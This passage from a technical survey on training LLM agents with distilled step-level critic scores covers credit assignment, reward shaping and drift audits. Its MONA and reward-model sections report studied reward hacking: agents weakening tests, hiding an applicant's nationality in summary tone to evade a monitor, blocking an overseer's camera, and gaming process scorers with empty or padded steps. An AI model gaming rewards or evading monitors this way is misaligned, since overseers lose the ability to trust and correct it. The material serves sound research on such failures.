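Two smaller gaps would take much less work to fill, because they need only labelled trajectories and no further agent training. No published study appears to compare how an outcome-aware critic, its student and people all judge agents' steps. No one seems to have measured how well prefix-only and outcome-aware students of the same critic rank the steps within an agent's trajectory, either.

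## Using the scores to train the agent

The student's scores affect the agent only through the policy update, so the agent can learn different things from the same scores depending on the rule that converts them into updates. AgentEvolver is a good example because it describes its rule in full, and a student's scores could replace its critic's labels.

### From step scores to token updates

Let $r_t$ be the score of step $t$, which in AgentEvolver is +1 for GOOD and −1 for BAD, and let $R$ be the outcome reward. Zhai and colleagues first standardise the two signals separately within the group, so that neither dominates because of its scale:

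$$\hat r_t = \frac{r_t-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon},\qquad \hat R = \frac{R-\mu_R}{\sigma_R+\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu_R$ are means, $\sigma$ and $\sigma_R$ are standard deviations, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant. The outcome enters at the last step, $T$, and the step scores enter at every step with weight $\alpha$. The advantage of a step is the sum of everything from that step onwards:

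$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T}\big(\alpha\,\hat r_k + \mathbb{1}[k=T]\,\hat R\big) = \hat R + \alpha\sum_{k=t}^{T}\hat r_k$$

Every token that the policy wrote at step $t$ then gets the advantage $A_t$.

Because the step scores are summed, a step also receives credit for the steps after it. Suppose GOOD is worth +1 and BAD −1 after standardising, and an attempt has the labels BAD, GOOD, GOOD, GOOD. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the step scores add 0.2 to the advantage of the bad first step and only 0.1 to that of the good last one. Summing makes sense for ordinary rewards, since an action's benefit may come later. But the critic's label for a step already takes later events into account, so the sum counts them twice. CriticSearch avoids this by giving each search only its own label, alongside the outcome term.

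Other methods combine the signals differently. *UserRL* (2025) compares equal rewards for all turns with discounted sums of future rewards. *A$^2$TGPO* (2026) rewards each intermediate turn for how much it raised the probability the policy assigns to the correct answer, and places the outcome reward on the last turn. One baseline in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) has a judge divide the outcome reward among the turns. If the shares add up to 1, extra turns cannot increase the total reward. But when an attempt fails with a reward of 0, its useful steps get no credit.

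### Standardising over attempts or over steps

Zhai and colleagues describe the standardisation in two different ways. In their method section, they average the labels within each attempt and compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ over those averages, so that long attempts do not dominate the statistics. In their experimental section, they report "step-level normalization", which would normally mean pooling all the steps in the group.

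The choice can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose a group contains two attempts. The short one makes the four Tokarev searches, labelled GOOD, GOOD, BAD and GOOD, but misreads the last page and fails. The long one succeeds after 16 steps, of which the critic labels 4 GOOD and 12 BAD.

| | Short attempt | Long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Average label | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Standardised outcome | −1 | +1 |
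| First-step advantage, standardised over attempts | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| First-step advantage, standardised over steps | −0.66 | +0.66 |

If the labels are normalized over attempts, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so GOOD becomes +2 and BAD becomes −2. The long attempt's labels then add up to −16. Even with a weight of 0.1, they outweigh its success, so training would discourage the opening step of both attempts equally. If the labels are normalized over steps instead, GOOD becomes about +1.36 and BAD about −0.73, and the long attempt's success outweighs its labels.

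Standardising over attempts also inflates the scores when attempts have similar averages. For example, if two attempts of 20 steps have 15 and 14 GOOD labels, their averages are 0.5 and 0.4. The standard deviation is then only 0.05, so GOOD becomes +11 and BAD becomes −29. Standardising over steps would give +0.6 and −1.6. Zhai and colleagues neutralise the signal when the variance is close to zero, but a small variance above that range can still inflate the scores. A weight of 0.1 can therefore have very different effects under the two methods, so a developer who copies the weight needs to copy the standardisation too.

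### How much weight to give the step scores

Zhai and colleagues tried four weights with the 14B policy on AppWorld. With a weight of 0.30, the policy solved 45% of tasks after 20 training steps, compared with 28% when trained on the outcome alone. But it finished at 43%, while the outcome-only policy reached about 55%. With weights of 0.10 and 0.20, the policy finished near 59%. With a weight of 0.05, it improved more slowly at first and finished at a similar level.

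They suggest that the policy with the largest weight may have overfitted to the judge's labels. That is plausible, but a larger weight also makes the updates larger and increases the reward for adding GOOD steps. Several checks would help to separate these explanations:

- Plot the share of GOOD labels next to the success rate. Overfitting predicts that the share of GOOD labels keeps rising while success falls.
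- Have people, or a critic from another model family, label samples from early and late in the run. If only the original critic's labels improve, the policy has probably learned to satisfy that critic.
- Rescale the advantages in the 0.30 run to the same spread as in the 0.10 run. If the decline disappears, the size of the updates was the likely cause.
- Repeat each weight with several random seeds, since the published comparison shows one learning curve per weight.

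Zhai and colleagues also propose starting with a high weight and lowering it during training. This seems sensible because the largest weight in their sweep performed best early and worst late, but they report no run that tests it.

### Why sums invite padding

If the update sums step scores, an agent can raise its total score by taking more steps that score well. In AgentEvolver, a GOOD label is positive after standardising whenever the group contains both labels, so each extra GOOD step raises the advantage of every step before it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly warns that repeated bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of a task.

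*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem in mathematics. In one flawed nine-step solution, the first three steps only planned the work and the other six carried it out. Summing the step scores gave the planning steps advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while the other six steps all received negative advantages. Policies trained this way learned to plan without solving the problem.

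Their alternative is to value an attempt by its worst step. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_T) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

Suppose a student scores the four Tokarev searches at 0.8, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.9. The agent then learns to add four needless checks of the answer, which the student scores at 0.7 each. The table shows the credit for the original four searches, before subtracting any baseline.

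| Rule | Search 1 | Search 2 | Search 3 | Search 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, without the checks | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Sum, with the checks | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Minimum, with or without them | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Under the sum, padding makes even the redundant third search look valuable. Under the minimum, it earns nothing. The change takes little code, because Cheng and colleagues only rescale the scores before the usual summation:

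$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\;r_i$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, as in their experiments, the third search gets more than 99.99% of the weight, so the rescaled scores sum to almost exactly the minimum.

In the main comparison, training with summed scores collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. The minimum rule kept training stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the average accuracy of the best checkpoint for three base models.

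| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step scores only, minimum rule | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Correct answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Both | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The combined runs used known answers for only about a tenth of the problems and scored highest with all three models. However, the lead behind the best-known figure, 53.3%, comes nearly all from one small benchmark, AMC23. Without it, the three averages for Qwen2.5-Math-7B are 45.4%, 45.3% and 46.0%.

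The minimum rule delayed exploitation but did not stop it. With step scores alone, the policy's correctness fell sharply around training step 270 while its process reward rose, because it had learned to write empty or irrelevant responses, such as "Thank you", which the scorer rated highly. The rule may encourage brevity, since removing a step cannot lower the minimum. An agent that answers without searching has few chances to get a bad score, which is another reason to keep the outcome reward.

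The minimum rule also suits mathematics better than agents, because one wrong line can invalidate a proof, while an agent can waste a search and recover. In the example, the rule penalises both useful searches before the redundant one and gives no credit to the search that found 1755. For agents, a gentler protection against padding is to average step scores over the attempt instead of adding them up, though padding with above-average steps would still raise the average a little.

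### Shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long known that extra rewards can distract an agent from its task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a safe form in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The developer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state $s$, and a move from $s$ to $s'$ earns the extra reward

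$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. For a language-model agent, the state can be the prefix, and the potential can be the estimated chance of success.

Suppose the chance of answering the Tokarev question correctly is 0.3 at the start, and 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95 after the four successive searches. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of 0 once the episode ends, the searches earn +0.2, +0.4, 0 and +0.05, and the final answer earns −0.95, for a total of −0.3. Every other attempt at the question also totals −0.3, whatever its length, because the intermediate potentials cancel, so the extra rewards cannot change which policy is best.

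They still distinguish between steps. If the attempt succeeds and the software sums rewards from each step onwards, the second search gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and the redundant third search gets $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$. The subtracted potential is fixed before the agent acts, so it changes only the noise in the policy-gradient update, not the average. This limits both the benefit and the risk, because potentials cannot give the agent a preference that the outcome reward would not.

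The guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged holds even for poor potentials. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) proves this for potentials supplied by a language model and checks it in a three-state problem. The agent can move forward twice to earn 1, or stay put and receive a penalty of 0.1. Moving forward remained the best policy even with misleading potentials 10 to 20 times the size of the reward.

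Their proof relies on discounting to shrink the final potential toward 0 over time. But an agent's episodes end, so the developer must set the final potential to 0. In the same three-state problem, with their discount of 0.9, a potential of −5 at the goal and 0 elsewhere would make reaching the goal worth −3.15 and staying put forever worth −1, so the best policy would be never to finish.

Attributed step rewards generally lack this guarantee. A critic's label depends on the action and on what happened later, and the labels do not cancel over an episode. An attempt with six GOOD searches receives more reward from its labels than one with three, even if both give the same answer. Ng and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not potential-based can make a worse policy optimal. *PGPO* (2026) estimates potentials for agents from groups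 of attempts and credits each step with the change in potential, but the classical guarantee assumes fixed potentials.

A developer can keep attributed rewards and limit how much they lower the agent's success rate. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, plus $\alpha$ times the average step score, with scores between 0 and 1. The step scores then add at most $\alpha$, so the policy with the highest expected reward has a success rate at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that is at most 10 percentage points. AgentEvolver's standardised sums have no such limit.

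### Rewarding whatever worked

Even a perfectly accurate attributed reward credits whatever produced the outcome, including steps an overseer would have refused if asked beforehand. For example, if a coding agent weakens a test and its program then passes, a critic whose rules concern only contribution would label that edit GOOD.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for this problem. They are mainly concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which at least two steps together earn an undeserved reward that neither could earn alone. An early step might disable a check, for instance, so that a later one can exploit its absence. Such plans are hard to detect because each step may look harmless. The method, whose name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, has two parts:

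- Each action's update depends only on the reward for that action. Later rewards do not flow back to it.
- An overseer judges how useful the action seems for the rest of the task, without observing its real consequences.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only by taking steps that the overseer expects to be useful. It gains nothing from steps that set up a later trick, though it can still gain from a single deceptive step, including one that misleads the overseer.

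In the main experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards. They differed only in whether earlier steps received credit for later rewards.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much they covered. With ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, it received a lower measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Because the model was already well trained for coding, the researchers prompted it to start as a "bad programmer", so its learning may not be typical.

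In the second experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. In this artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. For example, it described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality almost never triggered. The MONA model reached roughly the best result possible without nationality.

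The third experiment used a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. With a long enough optimisation horizon, the agent learned to block the camera and push in two boxes, but the myopic agent did not. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

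### Where outcome-aware labels fit

Unlike MONA, AgentEvolver uses labels that depend on the outcome, and it sums rewards so that later ones also count toward earlier steps. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in the blog post *MONA*, explicitly exclude "synthetic process rewards which are reverse-engineered from outcomes".

Another experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports that exclusion. In the loan-summary task, they replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of a frozen model's decision. Optimisation was still myopic, but the summaries again encoded the applicant's nationality in their tone, because the frozen model responded to tone. Monte Carlo step labels work in much the same way, so they carry the same risk.

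A prefix-only student is a less clear case because its input excludes the outcome of the step it scores, but its training labels depended on past outcomes. If weakened tests led to success in its training data, it may give high scores to weakening tests. Freezing the student at least prevents it from rewarding a new trick just because the trick worked. Retraining it on fresh outcome-aware labels would remove that protection, but the usual advice is to keep the student up to date. Nobody appears to have tested such a student in MONA's environments.

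Changing the labels alone would not be enough either. In the usual combination, the outcome term rewards every step of a successful attempt, including any hack. If the step scores have a weight of 0.1, even strong disapproval from the critic may barely reduce that reward. To get MONA's protection, a developer also has to stop the outcome reward from reaching earlier steps, or at least limit how far back it reaches. Farquhar and colleagues suggest an intermediate version in which only the next few steps count.

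### What judging without outcomes costs

Removing outcomes from the reward can also keep an agent from learning good strategies that no overseer would have predicted. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Training with MONA would probably not have produced it. The researchers accept this loss for future systems whose rewards developers cannot trust. In January 2025, they did not recommend MONA for existing systems and advised better monitoring first.

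The harm from ignoring part of the outcome reward depends on how reliable that reward is. A correct founding year is hard to fake, so a search agent could lose ability if the correctness of its answer had no effect on how its early searches were trained. In the test-writing experiment, the measured reward was misleading, and ignoring part of it produced better code.

Later work leaves the size of the performance loss uncertain. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the released data to confirm that ordinary training produced hacking in 91.5% of episodes of the box-pushing task and MONA in none. He then replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one, which is closer to using a student. His best agent never hacked, but it had few opportunities to, because it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. The poor performance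 may have little to do with the learned overseer, since the agent trained for only 1,536 steps and the original runs took about a million.

For language-model agents, the evidence is indirect. SRR-Judge's labels were based on the history before each step, and the student model trained on them still improved some search agents, so useful judgements do not always need hindsight. But hindsight can make oversight safer. Farquhar and colleagues cite work in which overseers are shown simulated consequences to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

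A reply under the blog post suggests a compromise for agents that operate a computer: let the overseer see the immediate result of an action but nothing later. That would catch simple errors such as a click on the wrong link, and it matches the input of a prefix-only student. A developer could also keep the outcome-aware labels but give positive credit only to steps that a second critic, given just the prefix, also approves. This would roughly double the number of labelling calls, and the outcome term would still need a limit.

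## Watching for drift from the critic

The student's scores can drift from the critic's labels as the policy trains. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* argues that reward models therefore need frequent refreshes, which makes the price of labels important. A developer has to find out when drift begins and what causes it, because the remedy depends on the cause.

### Three causes

Drift can begin when the policy reaches situations that the student's training data lacks. Suppose the agent learns to search a university's staff archive, and no trajectory in the data includes such a search. The student's scores for archive pages are then guesses, and labelling more of the old trajectories would not improve them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why more old data does not help for reward models trained on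 human preferences. A model that cannot fit every response perfectly learns the best overall fit to the old policy's responses. A different fit is generally better for the new policy's responses, and even unlimited data from the old policy would not produce it.

The environment can also change while the policy stays the same. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* that real interfaces keep changing through updates, redesigns and A/B tests after developers have collected their data. A prefix-only student can score even familiar prefixes incorrectly, because the correct score changes as the policy improves.

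The second cause is optimisation itself. Training makes high-scoring steps more common whether or not they deserve their scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) explains the danger with a standard result. Suppose a policy maximises its expected score minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best such policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid h) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,e^{r(h,a)/\beta}}{Z(h)}$$

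where $r(h,a)$ is the student's score for action $a$ after history $h$, and $Z(h)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and a useless action that the reference policy chooses 1% of the time. If the student overrates it by 0.3 and scores all the alternatives equally and correctly, its probability rises to about 17%. If the student underrates it by 0.3, its probability falls to 0.05%, which hardly changes the agent's behaviour. Real training runs stop well before they reach this optimum, but they move towards it. A mistake too rare to affect the student's test results can therefore become common in the policy.

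Freezing the policy's weights does not eliminate this risk. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* notes that a language model can also adapt to a reward through feedback in its context, so an agent that reads its own step scores could learn to raise the student's scores within an episode.

The third cause is a change in the critic, such as a new model served under the same name or an edited prompt. Agreement then falls in the next audit, even though the student is as good as before.

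### Telling the causes apart

| Cause | What the data look like | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations | Errors in both directions, mostly on new tools, pages or tasks | New trajectories from a policy that never trained on the student's scores |
| Overrated steps | Scores that are too high, mostly among the highest, and increasingly so as training continues | The same check on the policy that did train on the scores |
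| Changed critic | Different labels for old trajectories | A frozen set of trajectories, relabelled at intervals |

The frozen set is the simplest of these comparisons. Before training the policy, the developer sets aside perhaps 100 trajectories and has the critic label them twice to measure its ordinary inconsistency. At every audit, the critic labels them again from the same stored prompts, so any change beyond that inconsistency comes from the critic. If 5% of the labels differed between the first two passes and 11% differ six months later, the extra six points suggest that the critic has changed. The direction of the changes shows whether it has become stricter or more lenient.

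An old frozen set can miss a change that affects only new kinds of steps, so adding a few trajectories from each audit helps. If a provider announces it will retire the critic, the developer should run the old and new versions on the whole set while both are available. An open-weight critic avoids the problem, as long as the developer keeps the weights, the prompt and the serving software.

Separating the first two causes is harder because both produce disagreement on new trajectories. The best control is a policy trained for the same length of time on the outcome reward alone. That policy also reaches new situations, but its training does not favour steps that the student overrates. If the student is equally inaccurate on both policies' trajectories, unfamiliar situations are the likely cause. If its scores are much too high only for the policy it helped to train, that policy has probably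 learned to exploit its errors. The two policies may visit different situations, so the developer should compare similar steps, such as first searches or final checks. A developer who has tested whether the student's scores improve training at all will already have the control policy.

### What optimisation does to a small reward model

The best-known measurements of exploitation come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which could provide as many labels as they needed. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, and smaller "proxy" models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score. The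 gold model corresponds to the critic and the proxy to the student, although both scored whole responses and neither had hindsight.

As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gold score followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

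Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty weight above. A larger $\beta$ means that exploitation cancels the gains sooner. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using selections from up to 1,000 responses, and it still held for selections from 60,000.

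Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced exploitation. This is a risk for distillation, because a smaller student saves more computation but is easier to exploit. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score available at a given distance, so it can limit the damage from a flawed student without correcting the flaws.

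*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) repeated this design with newer models, using a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. A function of $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, fitted the results well. This quantity is only 1.4 times as large at 300,000 comparisons as at 600, so buying many more labels of the same kind is a weak defence against exploitation.

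Process reward models can fail in the same way, and faster. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B policy on competition mathematics using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, the average score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to stop after one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, so its output contained no mistake for the reward model to detect.

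Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the Skywork gain came from style. They had a language model rephrase the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rephrasing, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain. The rest did not necessarily reflect better mathematics either, since accuracy had hardly changed. The problems were probably too hard for so small a policy, so it had few ways to raise its score by reasoning better. The experiment shows that a process reward can rise without any improvement in the work, but not how often this happens when the policy can learn the task.

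*ScalePRM* (2025) gives a more balanced picture with a 7B mathematics policy. Its policies found three ways to exploit a reward model that wrote out its reasoning:

- They appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the reward model graded that one instead.
- When the reward included the share of correct steps, they split simple operations into many trivial steps.
- When the software divided each step's reward by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step.

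Format rules prevented the first exploit. With those rules and a reward based only on the reward model's final verdict, the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. A learned reward can therefore be useful under optimisation, but the safest version in these experiments made little use of separate step scores. A variant that rewarded only correct steps in successful solutions and penalised only incorrect steps in failed ones did better on three of the benchmarks (44.0% against 41.1%), but it also led to trivial steps when there was no penalty on the number of steps.

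An agent's steps are harder to split or merge because each one includes a real observation, but an agent can still make many trivial tool calls or pack several actions into one script. The number of steps per attempt and the length of what the agent writes are therefore useful warning signs, and neither requires critic calls. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained to write critiques began to repeat the same critique. Its responses became very long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. A developer should plot response length, process reward and outcome reward from the start of training. Minimum-form credit, which Zheng and colleagues describe as more robust than summing, delays such failures, but these checks are still needed.

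### The audit

Those plots can suggest that something is wrong, but measuring drift requires new labels. A reasonable audit goes like this:

1. After a fixed number of updates, draw a random sample of new trajectories from the current policy, failures included.
2. Save the student's scores, then have the original critic label every step, using the same version, prompt, settings and kind of outcome information as before.
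3. Have the critic relabel the frozen set on the same day.
4. Group the new steps into bands by the student's score. In each band, compare the average score with the share of steps that the critic labels GOOD.
5. Add extra labels from the highest band, where exploitation does the most harm, and reweight the results.
6. Have people label some of the steps without seeing either model's judgement.

The table shows an invented audit of 1,000 steps. Half of the labels come from the highest band, which contains only a fifth of the policy's steps.

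| Student's score | Share of all new steps | Steps labelled | Average score | Critic's share GOOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 30% | 200 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 50% | 300 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Above 0.9 | 20% | 500 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

To get the overall gap, the developer multiplies each band's gap by its share of all new steps and adds the results: $0.3\times0.02 + 0.5\times0.02 + 0.2\times0.24 = 0.064$. Averaging the 1,000 labels without weights would give 0.13, about twice the correct figure. The real problem is that nearly three in ten of the steps the student scores highest are bad, which neither average shows. This pattern points to exploitation, because a student that was simply unable to judge the new steps well would usually make errors in the other bands too.

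Because oversampling makes the weights unequal, the 1,000 labels estimate the overall gap only about as precisely as 730 randomly chosen labels would. If the critic labels a whole trajectory in one call, the developer cannot request labels for single steps. The developer can instead oversample trajectories that contain many high-scoring steps and weight each trajectory by the inverse of its chance of selection. A trajectory with a 10% chance gets a weight of 10, and one with a 2% chance gets a weight of 50.

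Human labels are necessary because the student and the critic can agree and both be wrong. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out this kind of error, since it treats the gold model's score as the truth. ScalePRM describes an extreme case in which a policy was rewarded for matching the majority answer among 16 of its own solutions. After 150 training steps, it was giving identical wrong answers. Human labels should therefore cover steps on which the student and critic agree, especially those that both rate highly. If people reject 12 of 100 such steps, the true rejection rate is probably between 6% and 18%. A rising rate would mean that the policy is exploiting a mistake the student learned from the critic.

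### How many trajectories to label

Suppose the developer expects the student and the critic to agree on 85% of steps and wants to measure this to within 5 points either way, with 95% confidence. If the steps were independent, the required number would be

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 196$$

But steps from one trajectory are correlated. Let $b$ be the number of steps labelled per trajectory and $\rho$ the correlation between two steps of the same trajectory in whether the student and the critic agree. The sample has to be larger by a factor of

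$$1 + (b-1)\rho$$

With 20 steps per trajectory and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is $1 + 19\times0.2 = 4.8$. The audit then needs about 941 steps, or 48 trajectories. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of steps.

| Steps labelled per trajectory | Factor | Steps needed | Trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 196 | 196 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 353 | 71 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 941 | 48 |
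| 64 | 13.6 | 2,666 | 42 |

Labelling more steps per trajectory soon stops helping. With the assumed correlation of 0.2, the audit needs at least 40 trajectories, however long they are. For human annotators, labelling five steps from each of 71 trajectories may be better than labelling 20 from each of 48, because it takes little more than a third of the judgements, although they would have to read more trajectories. The developer should replace the assumed correlation with an estimate from the first audit.

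An audit of 48 trajectories can measure current agreement but is too small to detect a modest decline. The difference between two such audits has a margin of error of about 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 85% to 80%, each audit would need roughly 900 independent steps, equivalent to 216 trajectories of 20 steps. Comparing the latest audit with the combined results of ten earlier ones, taken while agreement was stable, reduces the margin to about 5 points without auditing more trajectories.

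The audits take little compute. In a run of 19,200 trajectories, like the one by Fan and colleagues, 20 audits of 48 trajectories each would send 5% of the data to the critic.

### What retraining achieves

*ROBOALIGN-R1* (Wu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) is the most complete example of a teacher that keeps correcting its student. It trains a model that predicts video of a robot carrying out given actions. An 8B-parameter teacher gives each video a total score out of 10 based on six qualities, such as whether the robot follows the instruction and whether contact between objects looks real. A student with 98 million parameters learns to reproduce these scores and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Every $K$ updates, the teacher scores fresh videos from the current model, and the student is updated with the new scores.

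| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Time per video | about 2,800 ms | about 20 ms |
| Scoring 16 videos | 45 s, or 12 s on four parallel copies | 0.32 s |
| Scoring for 1,000 updates | 3.3 to 12.5 hours | about 5 minutes |

The student's scores correlated at 0.88 with the teacher's. A version given only the instruction, without the video, still reached 0.52, so part of the correlation comes from predicting which tasks are difficult. The same could happen with agents, so a student given only the task description is a useful baseline for any audit.

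To test the refreshes, Wu and colleagues compared the full method with a student trained only once. Videos averaged a total score of 8.52 with the refreshed student and 8.09 with the student trained once. The score for successful manipulation rose from 1.58 to 1.72 out of 2. This is the closest published evidence that periodic relabelling helps, but the teacher that supplied the labels also awarded these scores. An independent measure of visual similarity, on which lower is better, improved only from 0.176 to 0.173, with standard deviations of about 0.014. The comparison measured the final videos, not how well the student matched the teacher during training, so it does not show directly that refreshing reduced drift. Even the student trained once led to better videos than the strongest competing model, which scored 7.74. The teacher judged whole videos, so the comparison does not test the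 credit given to single steps.

Gao and colleagues derived how much retraining should help in theory. If a policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score increases by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Two rounds add $0.69\beta d$, four add $1.39\beta d$ and eight add $2.08\beta d$. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same gain but requires twice as many reward models. The derivation assumes the constants stay the same from round to round. It also implies that retraining does not remove the loss from random scoring errors, because choosing high-scoring responses always favours some that scored too high by chance.

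Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining with a 7B gold model, much smaller reward models and a 410-million-parameter policy. Over four rounds, the reward models became harder to exploit. For most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a little exploitation remained with every method they tried. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest ones. For a step-scoring student, the old labels also preserve examples of clumsy behaviour that the policy may return to.

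Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid collecting new labels. Every few updates, they retrain the reward model on the old data but give more weight to responses that the current policy is more likely to write. In tests on summarisation and chat, this produced better policies than ordinary training. Reweighting would be much harder with agents because the weights multiply across steps. If the current policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions, the trajectory gets a weight of about 38, so a few trajectories can dominate the training. The researchers describe ways to flatten the weights, but these introduce some bias. Reweighting also cannot supply labels for an archive search that appears nowhere in the old data.

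### Staying within the labelled data

Another approach is to keep the policy close to the data behind its step scores. *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Q-Evolve. In each round, the agent collects trajectories, and the researchers add expert demonstrations. A value model trained on this fixed set predicts future reward, and Q-Evolve converts its predictions into a score for each step. The policy then trains on the same trajectories as the value model. The update also limits how much the probability of each action can change, with a tighter limit on increases than on decreases. The agent collects new data only after this update.

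On ALFWorld, a 7B model scored 88.6 on familiar types of room and 87.3 on new ones after one round of Q-Evolve, which used 13,000 steps in the environment. Zhang and colleagues report that no ordinary reinforcement-learning baseline scored above 75.0 on familiar types or 77.6 on new ones, even after 320,000 steps. Q-Evolve had expert demonstrations throughout training, while the baselines had them only at the start or not at all, so staying within the data may not explain the whole difference.

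A more specific test uses the same value model only to choose among candidate actions while the agent runs. According to a PaperNotes summary of *Self-evolving LLM agents with in-distribution Optimization*, the scores then fell from 87.9 and 86.6 to 58.6 and 59.0. An agent that had only imitated the experts scored higher, at 60.0 and 67.2. The scores probably fell because the agent proposed actions the value model had never seen. Choudhury's PRM did improve an agent this way, so choosing among candidates is not always harmful, but a student needs testing on the actions the current agent proposes.

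Q-Evolve has no language-model critic and no distillation. If a developer copied it exactly and had the critic label every trajectory in each round, the student would have nothing left to score. The developer could instead have the critic label a random tenth of each round's trajectories, update the student on those, and use the student to score the rest. The student would then always learn from the same policy whose steps it scores. The policy could still exploit the student within a round, so the rounds would have to be short. Nobody appears to have tested this with an outcome-aware critic.

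### When to retrain, lower the weight or stop

It is best to fix the rules before training starts, because a rising reward makes it tempting to continue training. The thresholds below are starting values, and no published study has tested such rules on agents.

| Audit result | Response |
|---|---|
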